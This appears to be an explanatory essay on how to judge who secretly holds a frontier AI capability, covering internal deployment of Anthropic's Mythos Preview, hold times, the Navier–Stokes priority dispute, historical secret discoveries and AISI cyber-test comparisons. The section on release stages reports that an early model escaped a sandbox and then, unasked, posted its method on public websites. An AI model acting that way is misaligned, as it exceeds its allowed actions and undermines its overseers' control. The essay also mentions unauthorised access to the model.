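# Hidden holders of frontier AI capabilities: how to judge who else has reached a given level

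## How an AI capability can exist before the public hears of it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, released or not. Most people first use these models in products, usually a chatbot or a coding assistant. By then the developer's staff have often worked with the model for weeks or months, and during that time the company can do things that the public does not know anyone can do.

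A holder of an AI capability is an organisation or person able to use it at a stated level. A hidden holder is one that the public does not know has it. The number of hidden holders matters in practice. When a new model turns out to be good at breaking into software, the time left for repairs depends on who else already has a model that good, including people who will never announce it.

Claude Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a useful example because Anthropic described its early history in unusual detail. Anthropic has since released newer models.

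### From training run to public release

To train a model, a developer uses computers to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, first on a vast body of text and then on more selective material that turns it into a useful assistant. The developer saves copies along the way, called checkpoints or snapshots, and each copy is a model that someone can run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with Mythos Preview, mentions snapshots from various points in training and a separate "helpful only" version with no safeguards. Staff saw early signs during training that the model would be very strong. Outsiders learn nothing from a checkpoint unless an employee discloses something or somebody steals it.

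Next, the developer uses the model for its own work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment and reserves the term for systems that only the developing organisation can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can use it too. The narrower definition is more useful for the question of hidden capability, so internal deployment here means a developer's use of its own model for real work before public release, or without one. But the wider definition also covers publicly released models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company may run such a model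 internally with enhanced capabilities or weaker safety filters, so a familiar product can have abilities that no customer has seen.

Anthropic added a new step before releasing Mythos Preview internally. For 24 hours, only a small testing group could use the model while staff ran about a dozen quick checks, chiefly to see whether it might do damage from inside the company's own systems. Anthropic then opened an early version to internal use on 24 February 2026 without telling the public. In one test, however, an early version broke out of a sealed-off computer, as instructed, and then, without being asked, posted details of the method on several obscure public websites. Anyone who found those pages presumably would not have known what had written them.

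Next, some people outside the company get access. Anthropic shared early versions with some external pilot users, and gave the model to government bodies and two research groups, METR and Epoch AI, for testing before release. Such testers can learn a good deal about a model's abilities. In one outside test, on an unpublished machine-learning problem, the model rediscovered four of five key insights, while Anthropic's previous best model had found two. The testers worked under a severe time limit, so this result is a lower bound on the model's ability. Anthropic also told external reviewers more about the research advances behind the model than it was willing to publish.

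Restricted access comes after that or partly overlaps with it. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, named eleven partners that would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. One was Google, which builds its own frontier models. Anthropic said it had also given access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name, and that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The model's existence had leaked in March, but the public now learned its benchmark scores and what a few of the flaws were.

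Knowledge was uneven even within one government. According to Axios' *Scoop* (21 April 2026), Anthropic had briefed the US cyber-defence agency CISA on what the model could do, but CISA had no access to it, while a Commerce Department testing centre was reportedly testing it. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Anthropic later extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

Public release is the last stage, and the first at which anyone can try the model and judge it. Anthropic reached this stage on 9 June with Fable 5, a different model of the same class as Mythos. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic fitted Fable 5 with safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. So even after release, the public may be able to do less with a model than its developer can.

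### How long developers hold a capability

The attainment date is the day an organisation first has a capability. The announcement date is the day the public first learns that the organisation has it, and the hold time is the time between the two.

Delaney and colleagues, writing for the think tank IAPS, say Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Counting from 24 February to the announcement on 7 April gives 42 days, but a given capability may have existed for slightly more or less time. A testing group had already spent a day with the early version by 24 February, and the model's checkpoints go back further. But Anthropic kept training the model, so a particular skill may have appeared only in a later snapshot.

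The end date of the hold time is also uncertain, because news of the model leaked by accident. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune magazine, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store. The company confirmed that the model existed and that early-access customers were trying it. If the hold time ended that day, it was 30 days rather than six weeks. The right figure depends on the capability, because a hold time applies to a capability at a stated level and one model can have several. Fortune's readers knew in March that Anthropic had a model stronger than any it had released, and that the company's draft described it as far ahead of all others in cyber skills. The evidence that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system came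 12 days later. Six weeks is therefore the fair figure for the cyber skills that made Mythos Preview famous, provided the February version already had them.

Other cases are less well documented. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it in 2023. Delaney and colleagues infer that the internal period had become shorter by GPT-5 in 2025, citing three weeks of outside safety testing. That inference is weak because three weeks is how long METR, the outside tester, had access to the model. Delaney and colleagues concede in a note that OpenAI may have been testing it for longer.

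The public can learn about a model well before its release, so a long wait for release does not necessarily mean a long hold time. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) gives the example of an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level on a leading mathematics competition and was still months from release. The public already knew about that model.

More than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills in November that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they have released (Mills, 2026, *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm*). The sources are anonymous and "far more powerful" is imprecise, but some of the models' output is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that had stood for more than 150 years, and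 an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. In its reply to Mills, Anthropic took the existence of such models for granted: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The models are still unreleased and outsiders do not know when either company reached its present level, so they cannot yet work out how long these capabilities will have been held before release.

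The delays before the public hears of a capability may get longer. Mills's sources described a debate over whether to stop releasing frontier models altogether, because many employees no longer believe that the companies can release them safely. Companies also have a commercial motive to hold models back, as Stix and colleagues explained in 2025. A model that speeds up AI research gives its owner a lead, and selling it gives competitors the same help. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview raised their productivity about fourfold on average. The company estimated that this sped up its overall progress by less than a factor of two, but even a much smaller gain would be worth keeping from competitors. However, a model kept in-house brings in no customers, and Anthropic made a Mythos-class model generally available nine weeks after announcing the first one.

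### Who the hidden holders can be

The easiest hidden holder to picture is a known developer with an unannounced model, as Anthropic was in early March 2026. Observers already watch such companies, and the only open question is what models they currently have.

A known organisation can also hold a frontier capability without anyone thinking of it as a frontier player. State agencies are the obvious candidates. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from 19 April, cited two sources who said that the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying service, was using Mythos Preview, although its parent, the Defense Department, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". One source said the NSA was among the organisations that Anthropic had left unnamed. A list of leading AI developers would not have included the NSA, because it had not built the model.

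Some hidden holders are unknown actors, whom observers have not listed as candidates. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, and kept using it regularly. The public learned of them two weeks later from this article, which relied on one unnamed person and some documents. No survey of laboratories or chip purchases would have found them.

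Of these holders, only Anthropic had built the model. The NSA, if the sources are right, had been given access, and the forum users had gained it without permission. How a holder got the capability affects how easily it can lose it. Glasswing's partners use the model through Anthropic's own online service or those of large cloud companies, so Anthropic can cut them off, but it could not take the model back from a thief who had copied the parameters. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that the risk of theft begins as soon as a trained model exists, whether or not anyone is using it.

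AI Frontiers notes that someone who waits for a model's public release before stealing it stays months behind, so a thief who wants to be level with the leaders has to steal a model that is still internal. The incidents it lists are leaks of know-how and access, which fall short of stealing a finished frontier model. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models, and in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of the developer xAI.

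### Weighing evidence about a hidden holder

Outsiders seldom get proof about a hidden holder, so they have to reason in probabilities. The standard tool is Bayes' rule. It starts from a prior probability, which is how likely a claim seemed before the new evidence came in. It then needs a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With probabilities written as odds, the rule is one multiplication:

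odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a company has an unannounced model as strong as Mythos Preview, which is odds of 1 to 4. Then a draft announcement of such a model turns up on an unsecured server. The chance of this happening in a given month might be 2 per cent if the company has the model and 0.2 per cent if it doesn't, since the draft could be a forgery or marketing copy written too early. The likelihood ratio is 2 divided by 0.2, or 10. Multiplying the original odds by 10 gives 10 to 4, a probability of about 71 per cent.

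The leak was unlikely whether or not the firm had the capability. That doesn't weaken it as evidence, because the leak affects the result only through the ratio of those two probabilities. The starting probability also matters a great deal. If the observer had started at 1 per cent, which might be sensible for an obscure firm with no record in AI, the same leak would have raised the probability to only about 9 per cent.

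Further evidence multiplies the odds again only to the extent that it adds new information. If twenty newspapers reprint the same leaked draft, the likelihood ratio is still 10. Mills's two dozen sources should also be discounted, because many of them presumably work at the same two companies and hear the same talk. Together they count for more than one witness but much less than twenty-four independent ones.

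## Being first to announce and being first to reach a level

Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Forrest (2026) warned in *A Model Too Powerful to Release* that other models, some perhaps outside the United States, might already have reached its level. Forrest, a lawyer and former judge, compared the news with a claim she often heard at sentencing. Defendants who had been arrested once would tell her they had committed only that one offence, which was sometimes true, but others had offended before without being caught. Forrest had no evidence about any particular rival, so her comparison shows only that others could have reached the level already. The chance that the first organisation to announce a level was also the first to reach it depends on how long organisations wait before announcing, and on how much that wait varies between them.

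### Attainment, holding and announcement

The first organisation to announce a capability level may not have been the first to reach it. An organisation's announcement date is the date it reached the level plus the time it waited before announcing, so one that reached the level earlier can still announce later if it waited long enough.

Suppose laboratory A reaches the level on 10 January and announces it 90 days later, on 10 April. Laboratory B reaches it on 20 February and announces it 30 days later, on 22 March. Between the two announcements, the public thinks only B has the capability, although A reached it 41 days before B. After 10 April, the public knows that both have it but thinks B reached it first until A gives an attainment date that people believe. B announces 19 days before A because its delay is 60 days shorter, which more than makes up for reaching the level 41 days later.

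Reversals like this are rare when hold times hardly vary and common when they vary a lot. Their probability can be calculated exactly in one simple case. Suppose two laboratories' attainment dates are independent draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation a, and their hold times are independent draws from another normal distribution with standard deviation h. Neither laboratory then tends to be earlier or to hold for longer.

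Write X for T₁ − T₂ and Y for D₁ − D₂. Laboratory 1 attains first when X is negative, and announces first when X + Y is negative. Now divide X and Y by their own standard deviations and plot the results as the two coordinates of a point. Such points scatter evenly in all directions around the origin, so the probability of landing in any wedge with its tip at the origin is the wedge's angle divided by the full circle, 2π. One straight line through the origin separates the cases in which laboratory 1 attained first from those in which laboratory 2 did. Another line does the same for announcements. The two orders disagree only in the pair of opposite wedges between these lines, and each wedge has an angle of arctan(h/a). The probability of disagreement is therefore arctan(h/a)/π, which leaves

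chance that the first announcer also attained first = 1/2 + arctan(a/h)/π

| Spread of hold times compared with spread of attainment dates | Chance that the first announcer attained first |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 85% |
| Equal | 75% |
| Twice as large | 65% |
| Four times as large | 58% |

Real hold times seem to vary a good deal. The hold time was six weeks for Mythos Preview's cyber skills and about six months for GPT-4.

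These percentages are averages over all possible gaps between the two announcements, but an observer usually knows the gap. If both spreads are s days and the announcements came g days apart, the best guess is that the first announcer reached the level g/2 days earlier, with a standard deviation of s days. With spreads of 60 days, a gap of 120 days makes it 84 per cent likely that the first announcer reached the level first. A gap of one day makes it only 50.3 per cent likely, so when two laboratories announce in the same week, the order of the announcements is almost no evidence of which reached the level first.

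How long each laboratory usually holds its models before announcing them also matters. Suppose that one laboratory usually holds its models 90 days longer than the other, and that it announces 30 days later. With the same 60-day spreads, the chance that the first to announce was also the first to reach the level is only 31 per cent, so the laboratory that announced second is more likely to have reached it first.

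The formula uses a normal distribution, which allows hold times below zero. This is harmless when the average hold is long compared with its spread, but wrong for a company that announces almost at once. The formula also assumes two candidates that both eventually announce, so it leaves out any organisation that never does, even one that reached the level first. Finally, it treats each laboratory's dates as independent of the other's, an assumption that failed badly in September 2026.

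### The Navier–Stokes episode

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer to whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. The Euler equations are a simpler version for fluids without friction. By 2023 two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had shown that a version of the Euler equations blows up under an outside force that isn't smooth, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The prize problem allows only a smooth outside force.

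Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, took up this programme with the help of AI models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Progress was slow for most of a year. On 15 August 2026 they obtained a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and by 22 August they had checked it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof the most horrendous he had ever read, and the two men did not announce the result because they wanted time to rewrite the proof so other mathematicians could follow it.

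The news leaked as a garbled rumour. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a compilation of posts by the people involved, includes one from Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI, who had tried to trace the rumour. None of the people spreading it at OpenAI could name a source outside the company. In the versions he heard, Anthropic had solved one or perhaps two of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize problems, and one mathematician told him it was a different problem altogether. A public prediction that Claude had solved Navier–Stokes drew 3.4 million views, but its author later said he had no independent information.

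According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company set a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems because it had heard a rumour that two of them had been solved and because the model's performance had jumped. The Navier–Stokes prize question has four versions. Two ask for a proof that flows stay smooth, and two ask for a breakdown, with a smooth force allowed. OpenAI gave the smoothness and breakdown versions to separate groups of AI agents. It also set some easier problems, and nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours found a blow-up for the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. Staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The successful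 group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It found a Navier–Stokes blow-up with a smooth force on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and the Lean check took another 17 hours.

Reports disagree about when this effort began. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that OpenAI deployed the agents on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* and Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* give 1 September, but both take the date from OpenAI, so they don't independently confirm it. The later date does fit the length of the run, since 88 hours ending on 5 September must have begun between the morning of 1 September and the morning of 2 September. A run that began on 28 August would have finished by the afternoon of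 1 September. OpenAI says that training of the model began on 28 August, and Semafor seems to have confused the two dates. The difference matters because a start in August would have put OpenAI's effort before the rumour that OpenAI says prompted it.

Neither group knew what result the other had. On 3 September Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI that he and Alpöge would shortly post some work, and that there was confusion about which problem it concerned, but he did not name the problem. The mathematician asked for details so that the two groups could avoid competing, and Buckmaster offered to talk the following week. OpenAI finished its Lean check on 6 September, still believing that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes, and offered them a joint announcement that would recognise their priority. It learned that their result was for Euler only in the conversations that followed.

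Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that Buckmaster posted the pair's results at 11:58 pm New York time on 7 September, along with a statement about his dealings with OpenAI. OpenAI published its proof the next day, 12 hours later according to Quanta Magazine. Within three hours of Buckmaster's post, Anima Anandkumar of Caltech announced that her group had found a stable singularity for the Euler equations without a force. She had been working on it for much of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the result still lacked a rigorous demonstration of stability.

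### What the two sides dispute

Both sides agree that OpenAI sent its first prompt after hearing the rumour. They have not settled whether anything more than the rumour had reached it. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions and got no answer. He also says that he does not know whether it had and is accusing nobody. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that no one accessed specific user data. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* lists the facts that would settle the matter: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI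 could train on that data, and what the agents' logs contain.

The similarity of the proofs is also disputed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches appeared to be different, which Buckmaster disputes, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. At a press briefing covered in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, said that OpenAI had solved Euler by totally different means but that its Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to the pair's. When Alpöge began to read the Navier–Stokes proof, he thought it looked closer to another Euler proof that he and Buckmaster had not published.

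Buckmaster found the use of a force suspicious, because almost nobody else he knew of was trying that route and he did not think a model would arrive at it in a few days from the problem statement alone. But the official problem explicitly includes forced versions, and OpenAI says it assigned agents to them from the start. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, where Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers would have been the obvious starting point for anyone attempting a forced blow-up. Two groups that build on the same published work can end up with similar proofs without either copying the other. The resemblance by itself therefore cannot establish a leak through training data, though it doesn't exclude one.

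The remaining disputes concern credit. Bubeck's first message to Alpöge described a proof produced "with very little human input", which Buckmaster says turned out to be untrue. In OpenAI's published account, staff chose problems, moved agents and passed ideas between groups, which is closer to Buckmaster's version, although Bubeck says that nobody on the team knew enough fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics. Buckmaster also says that Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author. Bubeck replies that he meant a possible rewrite of OpenAI's own proof, which he thought an Anthropic employee should not sign, and that he never asked to remove Alpöge's name from Alpöge's own work. He apologised for asking, during a heated call, why anyone would risk their career over such accusations. Buckmaster calls the collaboration purely personal, but Bubeck says the pair admitted using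 internal Anthropic models. TNW notes that no independent process has tested either account of these private conversations.

The dates are more certain than the motives. Buckmaster and Alpöge reached their result for Euler with a smooth force on 15 August and announced it 23 days later. OpenAI reached its result for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force on 5 September and announced it three days later. The pair therefore announced first, but the results were different, and OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on theirs. The phrase "solved Navier–Stokes" also needs qualification. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the prize question as written is settled, but the version without a force, which most specialists care about more, is still open.

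The episode also shows how the timing of one group's work can depend on another's. OpenAI would probably not have attempted the problem that week without the rumour, and Buckmaster and Alpöge would have held their result for longer if they had not learned that OpenAI was on to it. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, suggests that merely knowing an unpublished solution exists may now be enough to prompt millions of dollars of AI work to get there first. In this case, OpenAI was responding to a solution that did not exist. It wrongly credited its rivals with the result, then reached that result itself within five days.

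### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, is a calmer example. Contestants sat its six problems on 15 and 16 July. On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of them, scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Former medallists had marked the model's answers. Google DeepMind announced the same score on 21 July, after the competition's coordinators had marked its answers. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the company had waited because the organisers wanted the students to be recognised first. OpenAI's researchers said they had also waited, until after the closing ceremony. Harmonic, a much smaller company, published its own gold-level result on 28 July.

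The announcement order here reflects how each company dealt with the organisers and how long its marking took, so it is almost no evidence of who had the ability first. Nobody could have shown a score on those problems before the contest, but a model able to earn it could have existed for weeks, and none of the companies said when its model reached that level. Even if attainment dates and hold times had spreads of only ten days, OpenAI's two-day lead in announcing would imply a 54 per cent chance that it had the ability before Google DeepMind.

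### Discoveries that stayed secret for decades

In these AI cases, the measurable delays between reaching a level and announcing it are days or weeks. Intelligence agencies have kept mathematical discoveries secret for far longer, and the best-documented examples are in cryptography.

Public-key cryptography lets people who have never met exchange secret messages, because the key that locks a message can be public while the one that unlocks it stays private. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed in 1977 with a practical system, RSA. Three employees of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had already done similar work. James Ellis showed in 1970 that such a scheme was possible in principle, Clifford Cocks found what was essentially RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a close relative of Diffie and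 Hellman's method in 1974. GCHQ did not disclose this work until December 1997, 24 years after Cocks's discovery.

A claim to priority that comes 20 years after the rival's publication invites doubt. GCHQ backed its claim with the first of six internal papers written between 1970 and 1987, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, and in 2016 it released copies of Ellis's original papers. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, reports that experts accept the claim, but he argues that GCHQ had found the mathematics without seeing what it was for. Keys in a military hierarchy travel down the chain of command, so strangers rarely needed to communicate, and the British did not think of digital signatures. Schneier mentions that the NSA has sometimes claimed to have had public-key cryptography before learning of it from the British or the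 press. Nobody outside has been able to confirm this, so it is still uncertain who had it first, more than half a century later, even though GCHQ has come forward.

The other case began at IBM, which designed the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, disclosed that by 1974 the design team knew a powerful way to break ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the target encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. Just before each of the cipher's lookup tables, the secret key changes both messages identically, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. Some differences come out of the tables more often than others, and the attacker can work out parts of the key by following the likely ones through the cipher's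 16 rounds. IBM designed the tables to weaken this attack. One of its rules was that, for any given input difference, no more than eight of the 32 possible pairs could produce the same output difference.

IBM published DES but not the reasons for its design. After discussions with the NSA, it decided that publishing them would reveal differential cryptanalysis and that the United States would lose an advantage over other countries. Outsiders worked out the method between 1988 and 1990, at least 14 years after IBM. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, by Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, presented it as a new type of attack, and as far as anyone in the open literature knew, it was new. Among the outsiders, too, the first to publish the method was not the first to use it. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining the technique, and Sean Murphy published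 the method in 1990, shortly before Biham and Shamir's papers appeared.

Coppersmith helped to design DES and wanted to dispel the suspicion that it had a secret weakness, so he was hardly a neutral witness. But the cipher's resistance to Biham and Shamir's attack supports his account, since they needed about 160 trillion chosen messages against the full 16 rounds. Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* recounts that Shamir then challenged Coppersmith to say that IBM had found no stronger attack since, and that Coppersmith chose not to answer.

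### How common independent discovery is

Cases like these suggest that someone else usually reaches the same result, and sociologists have tried to count how often this happens. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries made independently by more than one person. Robert Merton studied 264 more closely in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, and a handful had more. Merton concluded that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that most apparent exceptions occur because news of the first discovery stopped others from finishing.

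A list of multiple discoveries doesn't show what share of all discoveries are multiple, because nobody counted the rest. In the 1960s, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a way to estimate that share using the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of unconnected events. If the number of people who independently make a discovery follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, then triples should be m/3 times as common as doubles, and quadruples m/4 times as common as triples. Merton's doubles and triples imply an m of about 0.85, and his triples and quadruples about 1.3. With an m in that range, between 37 and 52 per cent of the discoveries that anyone made had more than one discoverer. The two estimates of m should agree, and one likely reason they don't is that historians notice a discovery with four claimants more readily than one with two.

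Newer work observes races directly instead of relying on historians' memories. Structural biologists deposit each protein structure they solve in a shared database, which records the date and usually keeps the structure confidential until the paper comes out. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used those records in *Scooped!* (2025) to find pairs of teams that worked on the same structure without seeing each other's results. The losing teams were only slightly less likely to publish than the winners, so the runner-up in that field normally appears in the published record, although the losers' papers drew about a fifth fewer citations. The database comes close to listing T and D for both teams, and frontier AI has no equivalent.

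The missing runners-up are the main obstacle to applying the historical rates to AI. Historical lists contain only known discoverers. Merton's 1961 list would have omitted GCHQ and IBM even if they had made their discoveries by then. Suppose each discoverer discloses with probability q. Under the Poisson model, the mean number of known discoverers is then qm and the mean number of silent ones is (1 − q)m. We can estimate qm from the lists, but not q or m separately. A recorded mean of 0.85 is equally consistent with everyone disclosing, which leaves no silent discoverers, and with half of them disclosing and m being 1.7. In the second case, any given discovery has a 57 per cent chance of at least one silent discoverer. The number who stay silent is also independent of the number who speak in this model, so a lone announcement would be no reason to think that fewer others are hiding.

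Memorable coincidences make independent discovery look more common than it is, while secrecy makes it look rarer, and there is no reason to expect these two biases to cancel out.

Timing is a further difficulty, because only about a fifth of Merton's multiples fell within a single year, and about a third were ten years or more apart. A second discovery ten years later supports the view that discoveries are in some sense inevitable, but it doesn't help in judging whether a rival has Mythos-level cyber skills this month. AI developers should reach the same level closer together than nineteenth-century chemists did, because they work from much the same published research, use similar chips and test themselves on the same problems. The Olympiad results fit that expectation, with three companies at the same medal level within nine days of one another, though the contest fixed the timetable and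 companies that fell short had less reason to announce their results. The high cost of training makes a close rival less likely, because it limits how many organisations can compete.

The historical studies count only people who worked something out for themselves. Even a perfectly accurate rate of independent discovery would therefore leave out hidden holders who borrowed or stole the capability, such as the forum users who got into Mythos.

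## What it means for two organisations to have the same capability

Counting holders requires a way to tell whether two organisations have reached the same level. This is fairly easy for a mathematical result, although the Navier–Stokes rumour showed that people can mistake one theorem for another. A skill such as hacking is harder to compare because it covers many tasks. A model may succeed at some of them every time, at others one time in ten, and at others only when an expert is using it.

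A level specifies a set of tasks, a success rate on them, a limit on cost and a limit on human help. Two organisations have the same capability at that level if each can complete the tasks at least that often within both limits, even if they use different models. A level is a threshold, so an organisation that barely meets it counts the same as one that far exceeds it. Two organisations that both meet an easy level can therefore perform very differently at a harder one.

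An organisation can partly make up for a model's lower success rate by paying for more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time needs seven attempts for a better than 90 per cent chance of at least one success. A model that succeeds 20 per cent of the time needs 11, so it can do the same job for about 1.6 times the cost if an attempt costs the same with either model. Repeated attempts work well for searching stored source code, where a failure wastes only computing time and a program can confirm that a crash is real, but they work badly against a live network, where one failure may alert the defenders.

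### Mythos Preview against GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, forecast at the time that other companies would release models with similar abilities in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about 16 days after the announcement, based on OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), which is dated 7 May and puts the release two weeks earlier. On 30 April the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results in which Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed almost equally well.

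AISI used 95 capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. In each, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The harder tasks include reverse engineering, attacks on encryption and unpacking disguised malware. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 per cent on the expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent. AISI gave margins of error of 8.0 and 8.7 points respectively.

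AISI also ran both models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with no passwords and has to work through 32 steps, stealing credentials and moving from machine to machine, until it reaches a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model got ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that the network had no active defenders and that models were not penalised for setting off alerts. Mythos Preview completed the attack three times and GPT-5.5 twice, and both averaged about 22 steps.

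These samples are too small to rank the models. On the expert tasks the gap is 2.8 points, but its margin of error is √(8.0² + 8.7²), or about 11.8 points, if the two errors are independent. AISI's first report gave Mythos Preview 73 per cent, which differs from its later figure by more than the gap between the models. On The Last Ones, two models that each succeed a quarter of the time would get different scores out of ten in 79 per cent of comparisons. For an observer who started with no idea of either model's success rate, three successes against two would imply a 68 per cent chance that Mythos Preview's rate is higher.

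But the tests don't show that the two models are equally capable just because they found no clear difference. The expert scores are compatible with anything from a lead of about nine points for Mythos Preview to one of about 15 for GPT-5.5. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) therefore claims more in its title than the tests can support. The tests can detect larger differences. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, scored 52.4 per cent on the same tasks, 19 points below GPT-5.5, and a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance.

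AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a May test of a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, against three for GPT-5.5. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in three of ten. If the two models were equally able, chance alone would give Mythos Preview at least six of the nine successes on The Last Ones 18 per cent of the time, and all three on Cooling Tower about 11 per cent of the time. Together these results favour Mythos Preview more strongly than either does alone, though luck could still explain them.

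### What OpenAI had on 7 April

The April tie was between GPT-5.5 and a version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had already improved on. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) judges that an early internal checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, and that the version Project Glasswing's partners received on 7 April was much stronger. Whether OpenAI had matched the early checkpoint by that day is therefore a separate question from whether it had matched the stronger version.

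OpenAI very probably had some version of GPT-5.5 by 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos. It released the model 16 days later, after a full set of safety evaluations, which usually takes weeks. If the version it had on 7 April was already close to its final strength, OpenAI had matched the early Mythos checkpoint by then. There is no sign in the public tests that it had matched the version Anthropic announced. Axios also reported, from one source, that OpenAI was finalising a similar model for a small set of companies. GPT-5.5 went on general sale, so the source may have meant a different model.

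The accuracy of Graham's forecast depends on which level "similar powers" means. If it means the results of AISI's April tests, a rival released such a model within 16 days, and even the short end of his range was more than five months too long. If it means the 7 April version's skill at writing attacks, he may have been about right. Epoch AI estimates that this version was seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, so the trend would have reached that level in about November 2026, which is within his range.

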